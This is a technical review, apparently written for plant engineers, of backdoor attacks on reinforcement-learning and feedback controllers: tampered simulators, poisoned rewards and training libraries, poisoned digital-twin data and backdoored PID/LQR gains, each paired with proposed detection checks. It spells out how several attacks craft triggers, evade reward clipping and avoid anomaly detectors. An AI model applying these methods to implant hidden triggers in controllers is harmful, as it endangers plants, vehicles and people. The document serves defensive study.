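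Benign return mostly stayed within the spread of clean runs, but in Waiter, Daze cut it by 11 per cent when clean runs varied by only about 4 per cent. A buyer who could train several clean policies might notice this drop, but a buyer with only the tampered simulator can't train any.

In further tests with the TD3 algorithm, Daze succeeded in 99.5 to 100 per cent of cases on the MuJoCo tasks. The claim that it did not reduce benign return there is doubtful for Hopper, because the published clean figure is identical to the one for a different algorithm and looks like a copying error. With DQN on Breakout, success fell to 74.1 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent. On Hopper, the length of the dazed periods affected success more than the poisoning rate did. The shortest periods gave success rates of only 25 to 40 per cent, while longer ones gave 95 per cent even at a poisoning rate of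 0.25 per cent.

The team then ran the policies for the two robot tasks on real robots. In Intersection, a Turtlebot has to let another robot pass before it crosses. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a foam plus sign hanging from the ceiling. When it was in view, the Turtlebot drove into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence from the real robots is videos and speed recordings from two runs of each, with no success rate. The team had also built the real rooms to match the simulated ones closely.

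### Domain randomisation as cover

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary it during training. They change friction, add sensor noise, blank out part of a camera image or disturb the commands, and the policy learns to cope with whatever the real machine does. This is called domain randomisation, and it makes Daze harder to spot, because a trigger can pass for a simulated sensor fault and a dazed period for a disturbance of the commands. Rathbun and colleagues report that their depth camera returned zeros for part of the image when it faced a bright object, which looks much like a trigger. They also suggest that the random actions worked as domain randomisation, which might explain why Daze left policies with a higher benign return than the other attacks did on three of the four Atari games. They think a careful attacker could use domain randomisation to make the attack nearly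 undetectable, but they didn't test this.

Legitimate randomisation disturbs commands regardless of what the policy has just seen and done, whereas Daze disturbs them after the policy has seen the trigger and ignored it. A reviewer can use this difference by requiring the supplier to list every source of randomness and provide a switch for each. If the simulator still behaves randomly with every switch off, it has a bug or has been tampered with.

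The same problem defeats defences that need clean data. Some defences compare a policy's inputs with a clean sample and remove anything that doesn't match. If the sample came from the tampered simulator, it already contains the trigger. Plants have an advantage over robotics laboratories here because their data historians hold records that the simulator's author didn't write.

### Reading the code

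Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the customer can read, but warn that reading the code can miss things. For the tank, the reviewer would follow a valve command from the interface to the valve model and look for anything that can change it on the way. The reviewer would also need an explanation for any stored value that lasts from step to step but corresponds to nothing physical, and for any step that returns readings without advancing the simulation.

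Reading a simulator's source code can reveal tampering even when the trigger is too rare to appear in a trial run. This doesn't work on compiled code or on simulators that are neural networks. A signature on the release identifies the sender but doesn't show what the release contains.

Reviewers can also check too little of the simulator. *Fox in the Henhouse* presents an attack on customers who train their policy alongside policies from third parties. The attacker supplies one of the third-party policies, which plants the backdoor using only legitimate moves. With 3 per cent of the training data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at its peak and cut the victim's return by 80 per cent. A review of the physics engine alone would miss it, so the review for the tank should include any model of the upstream unit's controller that came with the simulator. There seems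 to be no published trial in which reviewers searched simulator code for a planted backdoor, so how often they would find one is unknown.

### Replaying identical actions

Many simulators can save a state and return to it. The tester turns off all randomisation, restores a saved state, sends a short series of commands and records the result, then repeats this many times. A clean simulator gives the same result each time. Daze inserts its trigger at random, so some repeats would differ.

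The number of steps n that the tester needs follows from the same formula as the chance of meeting a rare trigger in an acceptance test, with r, the share of steps that the simulator alters, in place of p. For a 95 per cent chance,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

At a rate of 1 per cent this gives 299 steps, and at 0.3 per cent it gives 998. These steps are independent, unlike the states of a plant, because the published attack makes a fresh random draw at every ordinary step. A simulator can run a thousand steps quickly.

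Altered steps are hard to recognise, especially if some of the randomisation has to stay on. Suppose the randomisation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres to each level reading. With the valve 20 per cent open, the tank's level should rise 0.6 centimetres in a ten-second step. If the simulator secretly opens the valve to 80 per cent, the level falls 0.6 centimetres instead, two standard deviations from the expected value. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off by chance about 14 times in 299 unaltered steps. Only about three triggers would occur in that time, and the alarm would miss half of the replaced commands even if they all shifted the level this much.

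Engineers already run replay tests with a fixed random seed, the number that starts a simulator's random generator, to catch accidental changes. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training network defenders, replays its episodes bit for bit under a given seed, and automatic tests compare each replay with a stored fingerprint. *GzDRL* (2026), which connects reinforcement learning to the Gazebo robot simulator, reports that the learning curves of five policies coincided when they were trained with one seed and randomisation off. A backdoor can pass tests like these if its code draws on the same seeded generator, because its triggers then replay exactly as well. The tester therefore has to change the seed between repeats, and a stored fingerprint helps only if it comes from a version that the customer already trusts.

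Exact replay isn't always possible. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, can give different results even with a fixed seed, because the order of operations varies and changes the rounding errors. Those errors start in the last digits and grow over long runs, so in short replays from a restored state they should stay far smaller than the effect of a replaced command.

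Replay also misses any tampering that depends only on the state. A simulator that replaces the command whenever the tank is cold and nearly empty will do the same in every repeat. Developers have tested replay on simulators that had not been tampered with, but using it to detect a planted backdoor is still a proposal.

### Comparing with a second simulator

A second simulator by a different author can expose tampering that depends on the state, but the tester has to give both programs the same state and command and compare the next states they predict. The usual comparison moves a finished policy from one simulator to another and checks that it still performs. *UniLab* (2026), which describes a system for training robots, reports this test in both directions between two simulators. Success stayed at 100 per cent on locomotion, a dance and a wall flip, and fell noticeably only on a shuttle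 run. A backdoored policy would pass this test too, because the second simulator never shows it the trigger.

Simulators that nobody has tampered with also disagree. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), MuJoCo lets two touching bodies overlap slightly and separates them over several steps, whereas PhysX pushes them apart within one step, sometimes violently. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compares three engines with recordings of real cube tosses. MuJoCo was the least accurate. Its settings could be tuned to fit any single toss, but no change improved the average over all of them. Simulators of tanks and pipes don't have this contact problem, but two models of the same plant will differ in their valve curves and heat losses. The tester has to measure this ordinary disagreement first and then look for differences that exceed it.

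Another obstacle is the work needed to support a second simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes "simulator lock-in", in which a robotics team has put so much work into one simulator that supporting another is often impractical. For a tank, a few lines of arithmetic based on the balance of inflow, outflow and level can stand in for a second simulator. *PHYFU* (2023) similarly tests physics engines against physical laws. It generates many starting states, runs the engine without seeing its code and flags results that break those laws. It found real errors, two of which the developers fixed promptly, but they were accidental rather than planted.

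A check against physical laws can still miss Daze. During a dazed spell, the simulator computes the physics correctly, but for a command the policy never gave. If the simulator reports the outflow accurately, the tank's mass balance closes. The check therefore has to calculate the expected outflow from the command the policy sent.

### Comparing with plant records

The tester takes recorded states and commands from the historian, uses the simulator to predict each next state, and compares the prediction with what the plant did. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* shows that this kind of comparison can measure unintentional errors. Using it to look for tampering is a proposal, and running the same records twice, with different seeds and randomisation off, would help separate tampering from modelling error. A modelling error will appear at the same records both times, whereas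 Daze's alterations will appear at different ones.

Plant records can't reveal tampering in states the plant has never visited, which are often where an attacker would prefer to hide a rare trigger.

### Logging commanded and executed actions

The customer can record every command on their side of the interface as the policy sends it. The simulator may report the valve position it used, but a simulator built to deceive can report a false one, so calculating the position from the change in the tank's level is safer. With an inflow of 0.01 cubic metres a second and a command of 20 per cent, the tank should fill at 3.6 centimetres a minute. If it drains at 3.6 centimetres a minute, the valve must be about 80 per cent open.

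The log should cover training from the first step, because the evidence changes as the policy learns. Early on, the policy ignores the trigger and the simulator replaces many commands. Not counting the steps with a trigger, the replaced steps made up 0.12 to 0.23 per cent of all training steps on the Atari games and 2 per cent on Half Cheetah, and their share generally fell as training went on. Once the policy obeys the trigger, the evidence is a step in which nothing moves. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 ten-second steps would contain about 100 of these, so the simulated plant would lag the step count by nearly 17 minutes. A tester who starts logging late can still provoke dazed spells by sending commands that don't come from the trained policy.

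With a long enough log, the tester can check whether any pattern tends to come just before a replaced command. If the replacements are random, none should. A single odd value is easy to find this way, but a rare combination of ordinary values is hard to find because there are so many combinations to try. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that find such correlations and expect that keeping false alarms low will be difficult. They didn't build one, and logging is still only a proposal.

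### Why a digital twin needs repeated checks

A digital twin changes after delivery because its owner keeps refitting it to recent plant data. Anyone who can write to the plant's data historian can alter the twin without touching its code. Comparing the twin with plant records then becomes circular, since a twin fitted to false records will agree with them.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested this on learned simulators for robot tasks. The victim updates its simulator with 5,000 new records, and the attacker changes the recorded next state in up to 10 per cent of them. For a tank logged every ten seconds, that is up to about 83 minutes of records in 14 hours. Controllers that planned with the altered simulator scored 4 to 25 per cent lower across 12 simulated tasks. On a task in which a robot pushes an object, a detector that compared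 the new records with the old simulator's predictions did no better than chance. The attacker had kept the changes about as large as the simulator's normal errors. Discarding the records that fitted worst increased the damage.

The attack lowered performance in general and planted no trigger. The attacker also knew the simulator's weights and mostly altered its internal encoding of the states, which takes much more access than a historian would give. Still, the attack shows that a twin's own predictions are a weak test of the data that will update it.

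Checking against an independent physical law may be a better test. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a twin of SWaT, a water treatment testbed, to decide whether a change to the plant's network is safe. An attacker who altered 10 per cent of the historian records got the twin to approve an unsafe change in 78.5 per cent of trials. Adding a separate monitor that checked the tank's mass balance against the valve and pump commands reduced this to 12.1 per cent. The plant in the experiments was itself a simulation, and the percentages are best read as approximate, since plain counts from the stated 100 trials would give whole numbers.

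The monitor applies two rules. If the twin agrees with the sensors but the mass balance doesn't close, somebody has probably falsified the readings and the twin has absorbed them. If the balance closes but the twin suddenly departs from the sensors, the twin is probably wrong. The second rule applies only when the gap opens within an hour, because ordinary wear opens the same gap over weeks. Slow enough poisoning would therefore pass for wear. The monitor also fails if the attacker changes readings and command records together so that the balance still closes. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues don't consider that attacker, but a historian usually stores both, so an insider with write access to it could change them together.

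Digital twins also drift without any attacker. In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) list communication delays, lost data and worn sensors among the causes. They report that inconsistencies over time between plant and twin can still reveal attacks with few false alarms. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) measures the effect of drift by deliberately degrading a building's sensor data and comparing the resulting decisions with those based on the true values.

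A plant has no set of true values to check its twin against, but it can keep a frozen copy of the twin from the last full review. After each refit, an engineer can run both versions on the same list of states and commands, including the rare combinations identified as possible triggers. If the plant hasn't been near one of those states since the last refit, the new data give little reason for the prediction there to change much, so a large change needs an explanation before any policy trains on the new version. Measurements that never pass through the historian, such as a level read by hand with a dipstick, are a further check, because someone with access only to the database can't alter them.

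## Checking the reward and constraint code

Training in an accurate simulator can still produce a backdoored policy if somebody alters the rewards. An attacker can do this without changing the reward code, which looks like the easiest part of training to trust because it is usually short and the customer often writes it. Other software rescales and stores the rewards before they reach the learner, and the attacker can change them at any of those points.

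### A worked example

Suppose the tank policy faces two states, ordinary operation and the same operation with a trigger in the readings. In each state it can regulate the valve or shut it. Regulating earns a reward of 1 and the run continues. Shutting earns 0, trips the upstream unit and ends the run. A real tank would take much longer to cause trouble, but an immediate trip keeps the arithmetic simple. The trigger appears at 1 per cent of steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

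With untampered rewards, regulating forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and shutting is worth 0, in both states. The attacker wants shutting to be worth more than regulating when the trigger is present, without changing the values in the ordinary state. The table shows Q(s, a) under untampered rewards and four kinds of tampering, assuming the policy acts optimally after its first action.

| Rewards in training | Ordinary: regulate | Ordinary: shut | Trigger: regulate | Trigger: shut |
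|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed bonus and penalty of 1 | 9.8 | 0 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Fixed bonus and penalty of 5 | 9.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Adapted to what follows | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relabelled action, rewards within limits | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

When the trigger is present, an attacker using a fixed bonus adds 1 to the reward for shutting the valve and subtracts 1 for any other action. The policy still ignores the trigger, because it would lose more than 1 in reward by ending the run. The backdoor works once the bonus and penalty exceed about 4.3, or about 33 if γ is 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight.

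SleeperNets adapts the reward to what follows. When the trigger is present, the altered reward is

1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where the first term is 1 for the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Regulating leads to a state worth 10, so its altered reward is −9. This cancels the 9 that the policy would have gained by continuing, and regulating is worth nothing. The attacker also adds 8.1 to the reward of the step before the trigger, because arriving in a triggered state worth 1 instead of an ordinary one worth 10 would otherwise make the earlier action look bad. Ordinary values therefore stay at exactly 10. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. The traces are easy to see here, since rewards of −9 and 9.1 stand out in a task that only pays 0 or 1.

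### Attacks before 2025

The attacks from 2019 to 2024 were tested on games and small simulated tasks, but later attacks build on them. *TrojDRL* used the fixed bonus and penalty of 1 on six Atari games. After the attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent), the policies took the target action in 99 to 100 per cent of triggered states. In Breakout, a backdoored policy lost a life after about 24 consecutive triggered states, compared with 723 for a clean policy. The attack also worked when the attacker could change the states and rewards from the environment but not the policy's actions.

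Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, reduced the rate to between 0.002 and 0.003 per cent on four Atari games. Their attacker first estimates how much return the target action would cost in each state,

Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a⁺),

and poisons only the states where the loss is largest. The attacker also tunes the trigger so that learning it pulls the network's weights in the same direction as learning the game. Success was 100 per cent on all four games. TrojDRL, on the same tiny budget, managed 99.4 per cent on Pong but only 16 to 35 per cent on the other three. This efficiency costs the attacker more access, because the estimate requires a working simulator of the victim's task.

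Neither attack adapts its reward to the state, and Rathbun and colleagues built two small counterexamples in which no fixed reward works. One resembles the tank example. In the other, the policy can finish by a fast or a slow route, and the bonuses it might collect along the way make the slow route more rewarding. The backdoor then changes normal behaviour, which a buyer could notice. Something similar may have happened on a simulated racing track, where TrojDRL's benign return fell to 26.6 per cent of a clean policy's.

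SleeperNets reached 100 per cent success on all six tasks in that study, and its benign returns were at least 96.5 per cent of the clean ones. The version of TrojDRL that can't override actions had success rates from 57.2 to 99.8 per cent. BadRL's ranged from 0.2 to 99.3 per cent, though it was tested with a hand-made trigger instead of its tuned one. The hardest task was Highway Merge, a simple driving simulation in which the fixed-reward attacks used a bonus of up to 40. An agent there earns about 15 in a whole episode, so a single altered reward of that size would exceed all its other rewards combined.

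### Attacks that stay within the reward limits

Many training programs remove large rewards by clipping all rewards to a fixed range. In the tank example, clipping to between 0 and 1 defeats SleeperNets, because regulating in the triggered state is again worth 8.9 and shutting is worth 1. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) describes an attack that gets around clipping by changing the recorded action as well as the reward.

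Their attack, Q-Incept, searches each finished episode for steps where the policy did unusually well. It inserts the trigger into the stored readings, replaces the stored action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. In the tank example, a step where the policy regulated normally would be recorded as one where the readings contained the trigger, the policy shut the valve, the reward was 1 and the episode continued without trouble. From this record, the learner estimates that shutting the valve is worth 10. If a triggered step is recorded with regulating as the action, its reward is set to the lowest value, 0, and the learner estimates that regulating is worth 9. This small difference is enough because the attack only needs the learner to rank shutting above regulating.

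The team compared three attacks on seven simulated tasks, restricting each attack's rewards to the range of honest rewards it had seen. The tasks included Safety Car, which simulates a small robot car, and CAGE-2, which simulates defending a computer network.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
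| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

When the team did not relabel the actions, success on CAGE-2 fell below 5 per cent, so success depends mostly on the relabelling.

The Breakout row should worry a plant engineer. Reward limits had no effect there, and Rathbun and colleagues think this is because a single wrong move seldom matters in that game. The same is true of a slow plant. With an inflow of 0.01 cubic metres a second, shutting the tank's valve for one ten-second step raises the level by 1 centimetre. If the reward depends only on staying within a wide band, obeying the trigger barely lowers it, so even a small bonus is enough to teach the policy to obey. Daze relies on random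 actions doing harm, so a tank's slowness probably protects against it, but that slowness also makes the tank an easier target for reward tampering.

The opposite happened in Highway Merge. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the policy for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode at once. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers could use such features as a defence. For the tank, this could mean a reward that falls as soon as the policy shuts the valve while inflow is high, instead of only when the level leaves the band.

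### Work since 2025

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried TrojDRL with a range of fixed reward bonuses on 38 backdoor designs across six tasks, and no single bonus size worked for all of them. Their attack tracks the policy's benign return and the attack's success during training and adjusts the bonus to keep both high. It starts only after a period of normal training, because a backdoor is usually simpler than the real task and learning it early can keep the policy from learning the task. They tested the attack on 11 tasks, 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms.

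Continuous actions need extra tampering because a policy rarely picks the attacker's target action by chance. A policy that chooses between four moves will sometimes pick the target, and the attacker can then reward it. But if the target is a fully shut valve, a policy that can set the valve anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent will rarely come close. If it explores evenly, it gets within one point about once in 100 steps, and with a trigger at one step in 1,000, the attacker has one useful example in 100,000 steps. UNIDOOR solves this by changing the recorded action. The shortage of useful examples may also partly explain why TrojDRL and SleeperNets did so much worse than Daze on the continuous MuJoCo tasks.

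*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on optimising the trigger. The attack waits until a statistical test shows that the policy has stopped improving, finds the measurement with the most influence on the policy's output, and tunes the value of that measurement within the limits of the environment. In tests on nine tasks with the widely used PPO algorithm, attack success reached 97.1 per cent on Pendulum, 98.3 per cent on Hopper and 99.9 per cent on Acrobot, while normal performance stayed near that of clean agents. When poisoning started from the first step on Hopper, normal performance stayed near zero. A check that covers only early training would therefore miss this attack. A reviewer can also rank the measurements by influence in the same way and test the top ones hardest.

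The newest method, SpecDRL, deals with another trace. A learner keeps an estimate V of each state's value, and after each step it computes the error

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which shows how far the reward r and the next state differed from what it expected. An altered reward can make this error jump, and an engineer who plots it might notice. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes rewards that SpecDRL calculates so that the value estimates stay consistent to within a set tolerance. It reports near-100 per cent success on 12 Atari games. Atari is a poor guide to a plant, but the method does suggest that a smooth training curve says little about whether somebody has altered the rewards.

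### Backdoors under safety constraints

Safe reinforcement learning builds limits into the training. In the common form, each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the learner maximises its return subject to

E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the budget for a run. For the tank, the cost might be 1 for every step with the level above 3 metres. Other methods write the requirement as a formal specification, a logical statement about a whole run that a program can check, such as "whenever the level passes 3 metres, it is back below 3 metres within ten minutes". The training software then scores each run by how close it came to breaking the statement.

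A limit on violations per run does not rule out a backdoor. Suppose the limit is 10, a run lasts 1,000 steps and the trigger appears in 0.1 per cent of them. Even if the policy committed a violation every time the trigger appeared, it would commit only about one per run. A formal specification is stricter because a single violation breaks it, but the software can check only the runs that took place.

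*PNAct* (2025) planted backdoors in policies trained under such constraints. In normal operation, the backdoored policies earned about the same reward as the original safe policies, often with a much lower safety cost. Some of the original policies broke the safety limit, while their backdoored versions kept to it. An acceptance test that ranked policies by how well they kept to the limits would therefore rank the backdoored ones higher. *PNAct* suggests that the extra training terms, which push the policy away from certain actions, may make it more restrained in general. The backdoored policies did tend to be over-cautious and earn less, but caution in a plant controller would not raise suspicion.

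An attacker who can edit the cost code can do something simpler, which is to make it return 0 when the trigger is present. Training methods often combine reward and cost as reward − weight × cost, where the weight rises for as long as the policy exceeds its cost budget. Suppose throttling a valve saves energy worth 0.2 but breaks the level limit, which has a cost of 1, and the weight is 2. The policy gets −1.8 for throttling and 0 for leaving the valve alone, so it leaves it alone. If the cost code returns 0 whenever the liquid is cold and the inflow is high, throttling is worth 0.2 in that state and becomes the best choice. The attacker hasn't added a bonus to the reward, and 0 is an ordinary value for the cost.

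### What each check can find

The strongest check is a second implementation of the reward and cost functions. An engineer who hasn't seen the original code writes it from the specification, then runs both versions on the same states, commands and next states. Any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. The comparison should cover every training step, because the altered ones are so rare. If 0.003 per cent of steps are altered, as in BadRL, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one. Reward functions are usually short arithmetic, so rerunning one over tens of millions of steps takes little compute.

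The recomputation has to run outside the training library, on the rewards as the learner receives them, because the library itself may be compromised. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack called TrojanentRL, which hides in the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores recent steps until the learner uses them. The tampered buffer changes rewards when certain conditions hold, and every policy trained or retrained with the library inherits the backdoor. The customer's reward code would be correct, so reviewing it would not reveal the attack. Many libraries rescale rewards during training, so the engineer needs the scale factor for each step to recompute them. The engineer also needs any quantity the reward depends on that isn't among the policy's inputs, such as the pump's power use.

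Recomputed rewards can still match the stored ones if the attacker has falsified the inputs. In the tank example, the step that Q-Incept relabelled really did earn a reward of 1, and reward code that looks only at the level returns 1 again. Recomputing would still expose the triggered steps recorded as regulating, because they earned 1 but their stored reward is 0. To find the relabelled steps as well, the engineer has to compare the stored readings and commands with a separate log made while the simulation was running. The plant's physics also helps, because the record shows a shut valve at a step where the outflow continued. The separate log exposes invented steps too. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which adapts several of these attacks to controllers for mobile phone networks, includes an attack that writes such steps straight into the learner's memory.

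Limits on reward size are the easiest check to add. The rule that Rathbun and colleagues describe flags any reward outside the range that the honest reward function can produce, so it gives no false alarms if that range is right. On Q*bert, where honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, attacks with no limit on their rewards produced values from −5 to +6. The limit has to match the task closely. TrojDRL's penalty of −1 is out of range for the tank in the example, but would go undetected in a task that sometimes gives an honest reward of −1.

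| Attack | Limit on reward size | Recomputing every reward | Comparing stored steps with a separate log |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, BadRL | Only if honest rewards never take the altered values | Yes | Yes, if the log records readings before the attacker changes them |
| SleeperNets | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Q-Incept | No | Yes, except at relabelled steps that honestly earned the maximum | Yes |
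| UNIDOOR | Depends on the size of the bonus | Yes | Yes |
| SpecDRL | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| TrojanentRL | Depends on the size of the change | Yes, outside the library | No, if only rewards change |
| Cost set to zero in chosen states | No | Yes | No |
| PNAct | No | No | No |

Experiments support only the entries for reward limits against TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept. The rest follow from how each attack works, and there seems to be no published trial of recomputation against any of the attacks. PNAct escapes all three checks because its extra terms are in the training loss, the formula that the learner minimises, so the reward and cost can both be correct.

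Reviewing changes and testing unusual states can reveal problems in the source code of the reward and cost functions, such as a cost that drops to zero when the liquid is cold or a bonus that depends on an exact reading. These checks can't find attacks that alter the numbers afterwards in memory, as most of the attacks in the table do. A second person should read every change and ask about any condition that isn't in the written specification. Error handling needs particular attention. Code that returns a cost of 0 when a reading is missing may be an honest shortcut, but it lets anyone who can interrupt that reading switch off the constraint.

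The engineer can first test the rare combinations listed earlier as possible triggers, and then cover the whole range. Twenty values for each of the tank's four readings and ten valve positions give 1.6 million combinations, which a computer can try in seconds or minutes. The reward should change smoothly between neighbouring points, except at thresholds in the specification. The tests would miss a condition on one exact value between the test points, such as a temperature of 47.313 degrees, so they don't replace reading the code.

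## Checking plant data used to tune feedback controllers

Most control loops in a plant use neither a reward function nor a neural network. They use PID control, which multiplies each of its three terms by a number called a gain. With e as the error, the command at each moment is

u = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated e) + Kd × (rate of change of e).

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies several measurements at once by a table of gains, K. Engineers choose K to make the total over time of

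q × (deviation)² + r × (command)²

as small as possible, so a larger r gives a gentler controller.

Even a feedback controller with only a few gains can contain a backdoor. Engineers can now calculate these gains directly from recorded plant data, and an attacker who edits the records can produce a control loop that runs normally until a disturbance occurs at one particular frequency.

### From the historian to the gains

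The older way to tune a loop is to model the plant and then calculate gains for the model. Data-driven methods skip the model. Russo and Proutiere (2021) explain a widely used one, virtual reference feedback tuning, in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*. The engineer runs a test on the plant, records the commands and measurements, and specifies how the finished loop should behave.

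Suppose the tank's level should close a tenth of the gap to its target every ten seconds, and the records show the level rising from 1.00 to 1.02 metres in one step. A loop that behaved as specified would have had a target of 1.20 metres at that moment, because a tenth of 0.20 is 0.02. The records also contain the valve command for that moment, so a good controller should respond to an error of 0.20 metres with about that command. The software repeats this for every record and picks the gains that minimise

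(1/N) Σ (uₜ − Kθ(eₜ))²,

where N is the number of records, uₜ is the recorded command, eₜ is the calculated error, and Kθ(eₜ) is the command that a controller with gains θ would have given. A comparable method for LQR finds K directly from recorded states and commands.

A plant engineer would typically export the test period from the historian, perhaps filter it, and load the file into the tuning software. Someone could change the numbers in the data logger, on the network, in the database or in the exported file. The test period can be short, and Russo and Proutiere tuned their loops on only 512 records, which is 85 minutes at one record every ten seconds. Years of clean data before and after those 85 minutes would not change the gains.

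### A stable loop with one bad frequency

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, planted backdoors in PID and LQR controllers by altering tuning data. Their attack uses the way a loop responds to oscillations. A steady oscillation that enters a linear loop comes out at the same frequency, but larger or smaller. The ratio is the gain at that frequency, and the peak gain, or H-infinity norm, is the largest ratio at any frequency:

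‖G‖∞ = max over ω of |G(ω)|.

Here G(ω) is the loop's response at frequency ω. For a loop with several inputs or outputs, the gain at each frequency is the gain for the worst combination of them.

The attacker alters the records so that the tuning software produces gains that make the loop strongly amplify oscillations at one frequency. Later, the attacker makes something in the controller's surroundings oscillate at that frequency. No single reading acts as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't choose a particular target action.

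To keep the change hidden, the attacker limits how many recorded values change and by how much, and makes sure the finished loop is stable, meaning that disturbances die out once their cause stops. Planning the changes requires access to the records, knowledge of the tuning method and a model of the plant, which the attacker can build from recordings.

Harmful changes to the data can be very small. In one lane-keeping controller, altering 10 per cent of the values by at most 0.1 per cent of the largest value in the data raised the peak gain from 1 to 2.5. Altering every value within the same limit raised it to 5. In a tank whose level reaches 3 metres, 0.1 per cent is 3 millimetres. Many data historians save space by not storing changes below a set size, so their records may already contain errors that large. A reviewer therefore has little chance of spotting the tampering by looking at the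 data.

The constraints don't require the backdoored controller to perform as well as a clean one in normal use. Burbano and colleagues report that the backdoored vehicles in their physical tests had no collisions when the trigger was absent, but they don't compare tracking errors. An engineer who measured performance closely might still notice a difference.

### Results on cars

Burbano and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the cruise-control scenario, the attacker drives in front of an ordinary car, which the victim follows. The attacker speeds up and slows down rhythmically, the middle car copies the motion, and the victim's controller amplifies it until the victim hits the middle car, leaving the attacker undamaged. In the lane-keeping scenario, patches on the road make the victim's estimate of the lane centre oscillate as the victim drives over them.

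| Test in simulation | Backdoored PID | Backdoored LQR | Clean controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, runs that ended in a crash, attacker accelerating at up to 3.5–5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cruise control, runs that ended in a crash, attacker accelerating at up to 0.5–3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Lane keeping, share of the car's width that crossed the lane marking | 62% | 43% | 0% |

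The result for clean lane keeping is zero by design, because Burbano and colleagues first found the disturbance at which a clean car just touched the marking, then used the same disturbance on the backdoored cars.

The trigger doesn't have to be exact. When the team added random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² to the attacker's accelerations, the number of crashes stayed the same. With errors of up to 1 m/s², about 60 per cent of the crashes remained. The trigger depends on how much of the motion is at the peak frequency, so an ordinary disturbance with a similar rhythm could also set off the backdoor.

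They then put a backdoored controller on a small robotic car that followed another at 1 metre a second. When the front car varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres a second, the follower crashed in 50 per cent of runs. When the variation was up to 0.5 or 0.75 metres a second, it crashed in every run. A clean controller never crashed.

The paper doesn't test the attack on a process plant. It says the attack should extend to industrial automation, but that in closed environments the trigger would have to act on internal sensor readings. That requirement is too strict for the tank, where the upstream operator can create a trigger by making the inflow oscillate.

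### Calculating the peak for one loop

A PID controller's gains are visible to anyone with access to its settings, so a reviewer can calculate the peak without running the plant. Suppose the tank's outlet valve is under PI control, which is PID with Kd set to zero. In a common arrangement, the proportional term acts on the measured level alone, and the level then responds to its target as a standard second-order loop. Its natural frequency ω₀ and damping z are

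ω₀ = √(Ki / A), z = Kp / (2 √(A × Ki)),

where A is the tank's cross-section. Damping describes how quickly an oscillation dies away. Below a damping of about 0.7, the loop has a resonance, with a peak gain of

1 / (2z √(1 − z²)).

With A at 10 square metres and Ki at 0.001, the loop's natural period is about 10.5 minutes. The table shows the effect of changing only Kp. The last column assumes that the inflow swings by 0.001 cubic metres a second, a tenth of its average, at the worst frequency.

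| Kp | Damping z | Peak gain | Overshoot after a step in the target | Swing in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 16% | 1 cm |
| 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 37% | 1.7 cm |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 73% | 5 cm |

All three loops are stable. With damping of 0.1, the outflow also swings 5.1 times as much as the inflow, compared with 1.4 times at 0.5, so the unit downstream may have problems before the tank does. The formula no longer applies once the inflow swings by about 0.002 cubic metres a second, because the valve then reaches its end stops.

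The value of A should come from the tank's drawings or from a new, separately recorded test. If the reviewer estimates A from the records used to tune the gains, tampering with those records can distort the controller and the check in matching ways, so the calculated loop may look fine.

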